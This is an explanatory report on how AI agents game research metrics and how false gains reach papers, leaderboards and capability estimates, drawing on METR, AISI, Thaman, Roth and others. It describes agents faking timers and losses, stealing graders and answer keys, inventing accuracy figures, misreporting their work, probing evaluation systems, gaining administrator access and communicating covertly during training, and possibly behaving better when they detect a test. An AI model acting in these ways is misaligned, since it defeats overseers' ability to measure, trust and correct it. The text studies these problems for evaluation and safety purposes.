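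In July 2026 METR reported how six models did from that starting point. Each attempt could cost up to $10,000, including computing time, and last up to five days with access to 32 GPUs. The prompt told the agents to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm the promising ones with eight. Whenever an agent claimed progress, METR afterwards ran its solution more than 40 times. If the noise were 0.3% per run, as assumed above, an average of 40 runs would have a standard error of 0.05%.

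In the repeat runs, the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than the baseline, so none of the progress these models had reported was real. The other four models made real gains, including about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 produced roughly 650 variants, the number used in the example above, though its variants were neither independent nor equally good.

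METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes would be good enough to merge into the shared code:

| Agent | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the training schedule and give more of it to the last stage | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Let the model look back over less text in the last stage | 0.6% | Mergeable, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule until the loss hits the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
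| Opus 4.8 | Widen the training window in the extension stage | 0.1% | Mergeable, but less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the output layer's recent weights for the final check | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freeze part of the network once the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Load the training data more efficiently | 0.4% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freeze some small parameters for the last 40 steps or so | 0.1–0.2% | Mergeable, but less general |
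| GPT-5.5 | Train longer at the final learning rate | 0.1% | Mergeable, but less general |

The maintainer also rejected a memory fix by Opus 4.8 that had no effect on speed. The mergeable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving speedups of about 0.9% and 0.5%, respectively.

The estimates in the table come from the agents' own intermediate scores. They add up to about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.6–1.7% for GPT-5.5, well above the 1.5% and 1% that METR confirmed. Some of the changes may overlap, which would make their combined effect smaller than the sum. But selecting changes that scored well by chance would also produce such a shortfall, and METR attributes the overstatement in the agents' scores to statistical noise.

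The two brittle changes depend on the exact target. An agent that stops the first time the fluctuating loss touches 3.28 is in effect choosing the best of several noisy measurements within a single run. Freezing part of the network when the loss is within about 0.001 of the target saves time only if training the rest can still lower the loss to the target. METR calls such changes a special case of reward hacking, but the maintainer said late freezing is a reasonable technique that the agents had fitted too closely to this target.

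METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then calculated the budget at which a human would have done as well as each agent, which was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These budgets depend heavily on the labour estimate, and the one for Opus 4.8 drops to $120 if a 1% improvement costs only $1,000.

METR had first tried an older starting point, a five-minute record from November 2024, but discarded the results because the agents apparently already knew the improvements that followed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one. Those changes do make training faster, so repeated runs would confirm the gains, but it would be false to claim that the agent had discovered them. When METR asked the models about records after March 2026, none showed any knowledge of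 them.

The speedrun's timing rules correct for another source of error, differences between machines. In one case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on a contributor's machine. The contributor's new version took 86.22 seconds on that machine. Under the rules, this 0.52-second improvement was subtracted from the official record, so the new record became 85.58 seconds. Comparing 86.22 seconds directly with the old record would have made a real improvement look like a slowdown. On a machine 0.64 seconds faster than the official one, unchanged code would have appeared to improve by 0.7%, about half the gain METR confirmed for Opus 4.8.

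The contest has since moved far beyond METR's baseline. In October 2026, Brunborg reported in *N-gram hinted language modeling* that giving the model hints from stored word sequences cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds.

### Deliberate gaming, careless method and chance

In early versions of the task, METR's agents also deliberately tried to cheat. They tried to control the timer or report the elapsed time themselves, supply a model that was already trained, and make up the final loss. METR responded by moving the timer and the loss calculation into protected files and checking that each model starts untrained. The empty results from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 can be explained without deliberate cheating, since an honest but naive search through noisy results would produce them.

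Careless experimentation is different from both, and it can hide real progress as well as produce false progress. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 experiments by Codex and Claude Code on another track of the contest, scored in training steps instead of seconds. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, so it judged recipes on unfinished training. The agents also tried new optimisers without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, so they probably abandoned some good ideas. They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When the researchers had Claude remove components one at a time and retune the rest, the record improved by about 20 steps.

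Carelessness can be hard to distinguish from gaming. In earlier runs by the same company, some agents abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. An agent that may choose how many runs to average can stop as soon as the average looks good. Human researchers do this too, often without realising that it invalidates the test. Repeating the run will expose the false gain, but it will not show whether the agent understood the problem.

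Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, removed that choice by requiring an agent to train its recipe exactly eight times, on seeds it could not change, before claiming a record. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the usual 3.28, so that a recipe with no real advantage would pass about once in a thousand attempts. This is a strong test of a single claim, but it is weaker over a long search. An agent that submitted 650 independent recipes exactly at the 3.28 threshold would have a 48% chance of getting at least one through.

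The stronger agents in these 153 runs handled noise much better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had in METR's study. The instructions slightly overstated the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured it independently. In 42 runs the agent also found that the same recipe gives slightly different results on the same seed, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller differences by comparing two recipes on a shared seed. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut training steps from 3,290 to 2,726, a 17% reduction that passed the eight-run test.

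## How often agents game their metrics, and why

In Prasad and colleagues' benchmark, the judges found gaming in 57% of runs. METR had found it in fewer than 1% of the runs of OpenAI's o3 on a broad set of software tasks. Such gaps are common, because a measured rate is the product of three things:

rate = P(the task offers a shortcut) × P(the agent finds it) × P(the agent uses it)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. Only the last measures the agent's willingness to cheat, and most published rates combine all three.

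### METR's tests of o3

In 2025, METR tested o3 on two sets of tasks. It detected gaming in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a general set. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed the score at some point in every run.

METR's preferred explanation was that agents on RE-Bench could read the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to try. But METR noted that the RE-Bench tasks might also be harder, and that the two task collections used different software to run the agent.

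METR also searched the two sets of runs differently. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. On RE-Bench, researchers inspected unusually high scores and read every run in the three groups of tasks where they found gaming. Some of the 43-fold difference may come from this closer reading of the RE-Bench runs.

Humans who attempted the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which rarely happened.

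As described earlier, o3 said ten times out of ten that its plan for the Triton kernel was not what the user wanted. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said that its exploit was what the user wanted. The ten answers are good evidence that o3 could recognise the Triton exploit as cheating, but they don't show that it recognised all its exploits as cheating.

METR then tested whether instructions would help. The task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the resulting weights by more than a small tolerance. An agent could cheat by copying the reference weights and skipping the training. METR ran each version of the prompt 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to game the score:

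| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to game the score |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to the kind of solution the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| A statement that the script will help Alzheimer's researchers, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Rogero reprints these figures. None of the additions had a clear effect, but with only 20 runs, an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 46% and 88%, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement. The results do show that a polite request was not enough to stop o3.

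A software engineer on a short AI safety course later repeated the test with a public version of the task. A language-model judge found gaming in all ten runs with the original prompt. Adding a sentence that prohibited copying the reference model made no difference, and neither did a longer rewrite of the prompt that repeated the prohibition. The engineer noticed that o3 sometimes wrote about the task as if it were a competition, and added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification. With that warning, gaming fell to three runs out of ten.

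Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large, though the engineer tried several prompts and had checked the judge on only a few examples. The warning may have worked because o3 seemed to treat the task as a contest, and the warning fit that framing. When the engineer presented the task as a casual request from a colleague who was going to lunch, o3 went back to cheating.

### Rates in 2026

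In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived users or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, in about 80% of its runs, according to the risk report as quoted by Rogero. It tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric. The 80% figure includes runs in which the gaming failed.

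The following month, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR gave no percentage and warned that prompts and task wording also affect such rates.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The prompt told the agent to complete the task and did not mention cheating. Automated rules searched the agents' logs for six kinds of exploit. The rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate for o3 was 11.8%, compared with 0.7% on HCAST and 30% or more on RE-Bench.

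Some of the behaviour in Thaman's count is much worse than the rest. In one run, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It found an index file in a neighbouring folder that contained the answers, and copied them in two steps instead of the usual eight or so. The task description did not mention this file, so o3 broke no stated rule. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the checking program, which never loaded the model, and then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. In a real research project, those figures would have gone into the results.

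The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, where agents must break into a simulated system while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows the rates only in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%.

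Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) provide the best evidence that a model has no single rate of gaming. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, they ran four recent models on their own benchmark and two existing ones. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and an agent can pass only by cheating, each model gamed between 78% and 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks, none gamed more than 2%. The models' ranking also changed with the benchmark, as GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on Roth and colleagues' benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench.

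### Errors, misunderstandings and hard tasks

The simplest explanation, which Koppel gave for the AI Scientist's longer timeout, is that the agent received an error and removed the immediate cause. This can happen in any loop that feeds errors back to a model, but it does not explain most of the cases above. No error message prompted o3 to search the scoring program for the answer. Roth and colleagues left the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder the agent could open, and half of the agents that opened these files did so in the first quarter of the run. They probably found the files while looking around, before they had failed at anything.

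The behaviour may be deliberate even when an error triggers it. Rogero reprints reasoning from an OpenAI model in training whose program kept timing out. The model wrote that the tests checked only whether the program returned successfully. It chose to skip the computation for empty input and report success, and ended with "Let's hack." Someone who saw only the edit might have mistaken it for a clumsy repair.

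Misunderstanding explains more of the gaming. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it. Among models whose reasoning was visible, Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of exploits, which usually treated the exploit as a sensible way to save effort. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, justified inventing accuracy figures on the grounds that it had to produce a valid submission in limited time. These justifications don't prove misunderstanding, because a model can also justify an action that it would recognise as cheating if asked.

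A few cases look like ordinary uncertainty about the rules. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the grading tests, which contained a full reference solution, and used them to match the expected behaviour exactly. Claude disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without the test file. The result might have satisfied a user who wanted a working program, but it was useless as a measure of whether Claude could have solved the task alone.

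Access to the scoring code clearly matters, though it is hard to tell whether agents cheat more because they can see the code or because seeing it makes cheating possible. Thaman varied the access directly. Removing unnecessary files from the agent's environment cut the average rate from 6.5% to 4.1%. Moving the grader out of reach and making it stricter cut the rate to 3.8%. With two further measures, random changes to intermediate outputs and checks on each step, the rate fell to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved stayed at about 83%. (The 13 models' main rates average 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably includes harder or longer tasks.)

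Hiding the scorer doesn't remove the incentive to game it, however. When METR hid the test suite for one task from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests.

Difficulty has the most consistent effect. Thaman made harder versions of each task, with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, while leaving the same shortcuts available. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The rate of gaming rose for all 13 models:

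| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself, but 13 increases out of 13 are unlikely to be due to chance. Thaman also linked tasks into chains and found a sharp rise at the fifth step, the first where the grader checks the work against data the agent cannot see. At that point the agent can no longer confirm that an honest answer is right.

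Roth and colleagues also found more gaming on harder tasks, which they defined as those that models took longer to solve. The extra time may explain part of this, because an agent that works for longer opens more files and has more chances to find a shortcut, even if difficulty does not make it more willing to use one.

In the extreme case, the task is impossible. AISI misconfigured one of its tests so that nobody could solve it. The agent kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. The pipeline apparently gave the agent no reason to stop and report that the test could not be solved.

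### Habits reinforced in training

Most recent models go through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns high scores on tasks more likely. If a model earns a high score by cheating, training reinforces the cheating too.

A simplified calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a model tries an exploit with probability q and works honestly otherwise. The exploit earns an average reward of r_c and honest work earns r_h, so the expected reward is

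J = q × r_c + (1 − q) × r_h.

Training usually adjusts a quantity like the log-odds of the exploit, θ = ln(q ÷ (1 − q)). The effect of θ on the expected reward is

dJ/dθ = q × (1 − q) × (r_c − r_h).

Training therefore pushes the model towards the exploit whenever the exploit earns more reward on average than honest work. On a hard task where honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and the exploit 90%, the difference is 0.7 and the push is strong. On an easy task where honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, the difference is −0.05, so training slightly favours honesty. If q is zero, there is no push, because a model that never tries the exploit is never rewarded for it. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests why a model might learn to cheat mainly on hard tasks.

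Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models fits this account. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the same base model, then trained V3 mostly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3's rate of gaming was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, and the gap appeared in all four groups of tasks. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, because the comparison is between two complete training processes. V3 may have learned from its examples how a helpful assistant normally behaves, and R1-Zero had no such examples.

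The study found the same pattern among OpenAI's models, with a rate of 0.9% for GPT-4o and rates of 6.8% to 11.8% for the company's reasoning models. But Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, and its Claude 4.5 models had rates of zero on the standard tasks. The rate evidently depends heavily on what the training rewards and what else the developer trains for.

Other evidence comes from a 2026 experiment, described by Rogero, in which OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research studied versions of o3 over the course of training. The researchers gave the model beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, and then made these conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training progressed. An agent with this tendency would cause trouble in a research loop even without training on that particular task, because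 the loop gives it a new grader to satisfy.

In one programming task, METR found that o3 often assumed its files included the correct answers and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted these runs as gaming because training might have taught o3 to look for an answer key, but acknowledged that it is odd to accuse a model of stealing answers that don't exist.

Anthropic studied the consequences of this kind of gaming in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to both Thaman and Rogero, a model that learned to game its coding tasks during reinforcement learning also deceived people, interfered with monitoring and sabotaged safety research in some tests. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

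The study is strong evidence that gaming learned in training can spread to new situations, but weaker evidence about how often ordinary training teaches a model to game its tasks. Its most surprising result is that telling the model during training that gaming the tasks was acceptable made the other misbehaviour much less common. One explanation is that the model then learned to follow an odd instruction rather than to break rules, though Rogero notes that researchers still poorly understand why the method works.

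### Does it help to tell agents not to cheat?

METR's requests had almost no effect on o3. However, the agents in Li and colleagues' early experiments rarely broke an explicit ban, though the researchers gave no rate. Roth and colleagues' test comes closest to resolving this conflict.

They took 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and gave each a folder called `admin/`, which contained the reference solution and the grading tests. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but, in the version they print, did not tell agents to stay out. Monitoring software recorded every time an agent opened one of the files. Each of five models attempted all the tasks with no warning and with four warnings of increasing detail:

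| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking vulnerabilities" | "Avoid information leaks" | "Leave solution and test files alone" | "Don't read admin/" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

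The column headings paraphrase the warnings. For every model except Gemini, even the vaguest warning cut the rate roughly in half, and a specific one nearly eliminated the behaviour. GLM-5.2 was also one of the two agents Li and colleagues used, so their observation that gaming was rare under a ban is quite plausible.

Gemini opened the files more often after the vague warning than with no warning. The increase is small enough to be chance, but the warning mentions that the environment may contain a vulnerability, which could encourage a model to look for it. In one run, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution was that vulnerability and decided that it was legitimate problem-solving. GLM-5.2 found a different way around the most specific rule. It had already run two of the scripts in the folder, and reasoned that the rule prohibited reading them but not running them.

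The rates could understate or overstate cheating. The monitoring recorded only access to the planted files, so it missed any other kind of cheating. It also didn't record how agents used the files, so an agent that opened a test file by accident counted the same as one that copied the solution.

Newer models probably do obey such instructions better than o3 did, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Prasad and colleagues' agents were also recent, and their rule specifically excluded gains from leaked data, yet it lowered gaming by only 6.2 percentage points. The difference may lie in what an agent must do to obey each rule. Under Roth and colleagues' instruction, it only has to leave a folder closed. Prasad and colleagues' rule is harder to follow because the agent has to recognise a leak in the data it is supposed to analyse, then give up a method that visibly improves its score, so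 it can break the rule through careless modelling alone.

In a research loop, a ban should therefore work best on something like a named file, a fixed time limit or a protected evaluator. "Don't edit the timeout" is easy to follow, but "Don't overfit" is much harder, even for an agent that is trying to comply. Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because a designer who knew exactly where the loophole was could usually close it.

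### Do more capable models cheat more?

More capable models can find loopholes that weaker ones would miss, but they also solve more tasks honestly and so have less need to cheat. Studies disagree about which effect is stronger. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, a coding tool company, which found that more capable models generally gamed more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same trend, except for Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models gamed less on *SpecBench*, and AISI found no clear trend.

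The exceptions suggest that a model's developer matters more than its capability. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of tasks and had a gaming rate of zero, while o3 solved 87.9% and had a gaming rate of 11.8%. AISI drew a similar conclusion from its own tests and attributed much of the variation to how developers train their models.

Studies also count different things. A weak model may look honest on a task that can be passed only by cheating, because it cannot work out how to cheat. But it may look worse when the task has an honest solution, because it gives up on that solution sooner than a stronger model would. A fair comparison would match models on how often they can solve the task honestly, and few studies do that.

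The newest results favour OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a tracker that the safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, which tests agents repeatedly in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of its runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. However, Gray Swan defines gaming broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using, which is harmful but not the same as faking a research result.

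Low cheating rates may also partly reflect an ability to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

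The results are tentative, as peralice stresses, and they have a more innocent interpretation. A line about measuring behaviour also suggests that the user cares how the agent gets its result, and Fable 5.2 may simply be better at inferring this. METR had already raised the more worrying possibility in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, warning that if later models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection.

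peralice also tried Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader and no planted trap, and raised the target score to make honest success difficult. There the model still cheated. It moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader measured, and tailored its code to the test cases.

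## How false gains reach papers, leaderboards and estimates of AI progress

The agent that runs an experiment usually also writes the account that other people read. In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Coding agents also misreport their work in everyday use. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce studied real coding sessions and found high rates of "overselling", or lying about whether a task had succeeded, and of attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the transcripts were severe cases.

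A paper can mislead without a lie, however, if the agent leaves out how it got the result.

### What the finished paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper: Agent Laboratory and the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist. They looked for four faults:

- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** the system tests its method on datasets that flatter it.
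- **Data leakage:** test data influences the training.
- **Metric misuse:** the system reports whichever measure looks best.
- **Post-hoc selection bias:** the system tries several versions on the test data and reports only the winner.

The researchers invented a task so that no model could have seen it before. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (for instance, exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol) determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject".

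To test for leakage, researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher accuracy would mean something was wrong. Neither the AI Scientist nor Agent Laboratory looked at the test labels in its 20 runs. But the AI Scientist reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four runs, because it had made up its own dataset or used only part of the one supplied. Its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset or used only part of the supplied one in two runs, and disclosed it in neither paper. One of those papers reported an accuracy of 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so the accuracy alone would not have raised suspicion.

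For the benchmark test, each system could choose from 20 datasets with meaningless names. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five groups when the prompt gave the best previous accuracy on each dataset, compared with 18% when it did not. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets listed, whichever they were.

The results for metrics also look more like carelessness than cheating. The researchers defined two equally reasonable accuracy measures and corrupted the labels so that one of them came out lower. When the prompt listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used something else.

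The evidence for post-hoc selection is much stronger. Both systems use a language model to decide which experiment to build on or report. Luo and colleagues gave it five candidates whose training, validation and test results all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores and choose as before:

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist, original | AI Scientist, reversed |
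|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing the best of several candidates by test accuracy inflates the reported result more when the test set is small. Suppose five candidates each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. With 10,000 test examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and the winner's will be about 0.5 points too high on average. With 200 examples, it will be about 3.3 points too high. In either case, the paper would report the winner's test accuracy correctly, but a reader could not tell that four other candidates had scored lower.

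Peer reviewers normally see only the paper and sometimes the code. Papers by AI systems, with varying amounts of human help, had already passed review at workshops and at one main conference by 2025. To find out what reviewers miss, the researchers asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to audit 200 projects for each fault. Half of the projects had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

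| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. A newer model would probably make better use of the logs, but no model can recover information that the paper omits. This is a good reason to adopt the researchers' main recommendation, that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with AI-generated papers.

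Even with the logs, the auditor would be unreliable by itself. It found 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given fault, more than three quarters of its flags would be false. The test may also have been easier than real auditing, because the researchers planted many of the leakage and metric faults by hand and edited the logs to match. They did not test whether the systems could manipulate an AI reviewer, though human authors have already hidden messages in papers to influence AI reviewers.

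### From the leaderboard back into training

A benchmark score usually comes with even less context than a paper does. In June 2026 Cursor used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in existing software. According to Rogero, the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

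If an agent scored 60% (an invented figure) on such a benchmark, it would have worked out solutions to only about 22% of the tasks. Its honest score could be anywhere from about 22% to 60%, because it might have solved some or all of the tasks whose solutions it looked up. An audit can show that an agent took a shortcut, but measuring what it could have done otherwise requires another run with the shortcut closed.

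Corrections tend to come after a score has spread. Sakana announced its AI CUDA Engineer's speedups before an outsider found they were false, and PostTrainBench's team re-audited its leaderboard months after publishing the first scores.

A false score can also affect the next model if developers train on the outputs that earned it. Rogero describes a harmless example at OpenAI, where a scoring model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on some of these outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT brought up goblins excessively.

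In a more serious case, before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It revoked the access and fixed the flaws but continued the training, and within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero argues that the training had reinforced cooperation in finding exploits. This is plausible, but the sequence of events alone does not show how much the training contributed.

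### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Gaming also distorts estimates of what AI can do. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives a model software tasks that take people anywhere from minutes to a day or more, records which ones it completes, and fits a curve. A standard form of the curve is

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

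where P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gamed so many of these tasks in June 2026 that the result depended mainly on how METR treated the gamed runs. METR (2026) gave three estimates:

| Treatment of gamed runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
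| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of them robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first method put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last method put it far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

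A small example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a set of tasks and has s honest successes, f honest failures and g gamed runs. Let q be the share of the gamed runs that it would have completed honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Its true success rate is then

(s + q × g) ÷ (s + f + g).

Nobody knows q, so each way of scoring the gamed runs is a guess at its value. Counting them as failures sets q to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Dropping them gives s ÷ (s + f), which is the same as assuming the model would have done as well on the gamed runs as on the others.

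Take ten runs on 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four gamed runs. The success rate is 30% if the gamed runs are failures, 50% without them and 70% if they are successes. To turn these into time horizons, β has to come from somewhere. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's May 2026 figures for the best public models: they complete 12-hour tasks half the time and 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. These figures imply that β is about 2/3, and the horizon is therefore

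h = 16 hours × (p ÷ (1 − p))^1.5,

where p is the success rate. The same ten runs give a horizon of 4.5, 16 or 57 hours. METR fits its curve to many tasks of different lengths, so this is only a rough model of its calculation, but it shows how a modest disagreement about success rates becomes a large one about time horizons.

Dropping the gamed runs probably overstates the model's ability. Agents game hard tasks more often than easy ones, so the gamed runs are likely to include many that the model would otherwise have failed. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours.

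METR's usual method, which counts every gamed run as a failure, makes sense for anyone who wants to use the model's work, since a faked solution is of no use to them. It is less suitable for judging danger because it gives a low estimate of the model's ability, and an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could automate AI research needs to avoid underestimating it. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Those are reasonable grounds for a judgement but weaker than a direct measurement.

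Gaming does the most damage on long tasks, because there are so few of them. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Metavert also reports that, when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the recorded successes illegitimate. Under the curve above, removing 16% of the successes from a 50% success rate would lower the horizon by nearly 40%. When METR (2026) revised the collection in January, it changed or removed tasks that were easy to game, but Sol found ways to game what remained.

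Other errors in the time horizon are smaller. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the highest and lowest estimates for Sol differ by a factor of at least 24. ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

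That stability may not extend to gaming. If gaming changed every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same, but gaming rates vary. Under METR's usual method, a model that stops cheating can get a longer horizon without becoming more capable, because it honestly completes some tasks it used to fail by cheating. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models reportedly cheat much less, so part of any recent rise in their horizons could come from better behaviour. Nobody has published an estimate of how large that part is.

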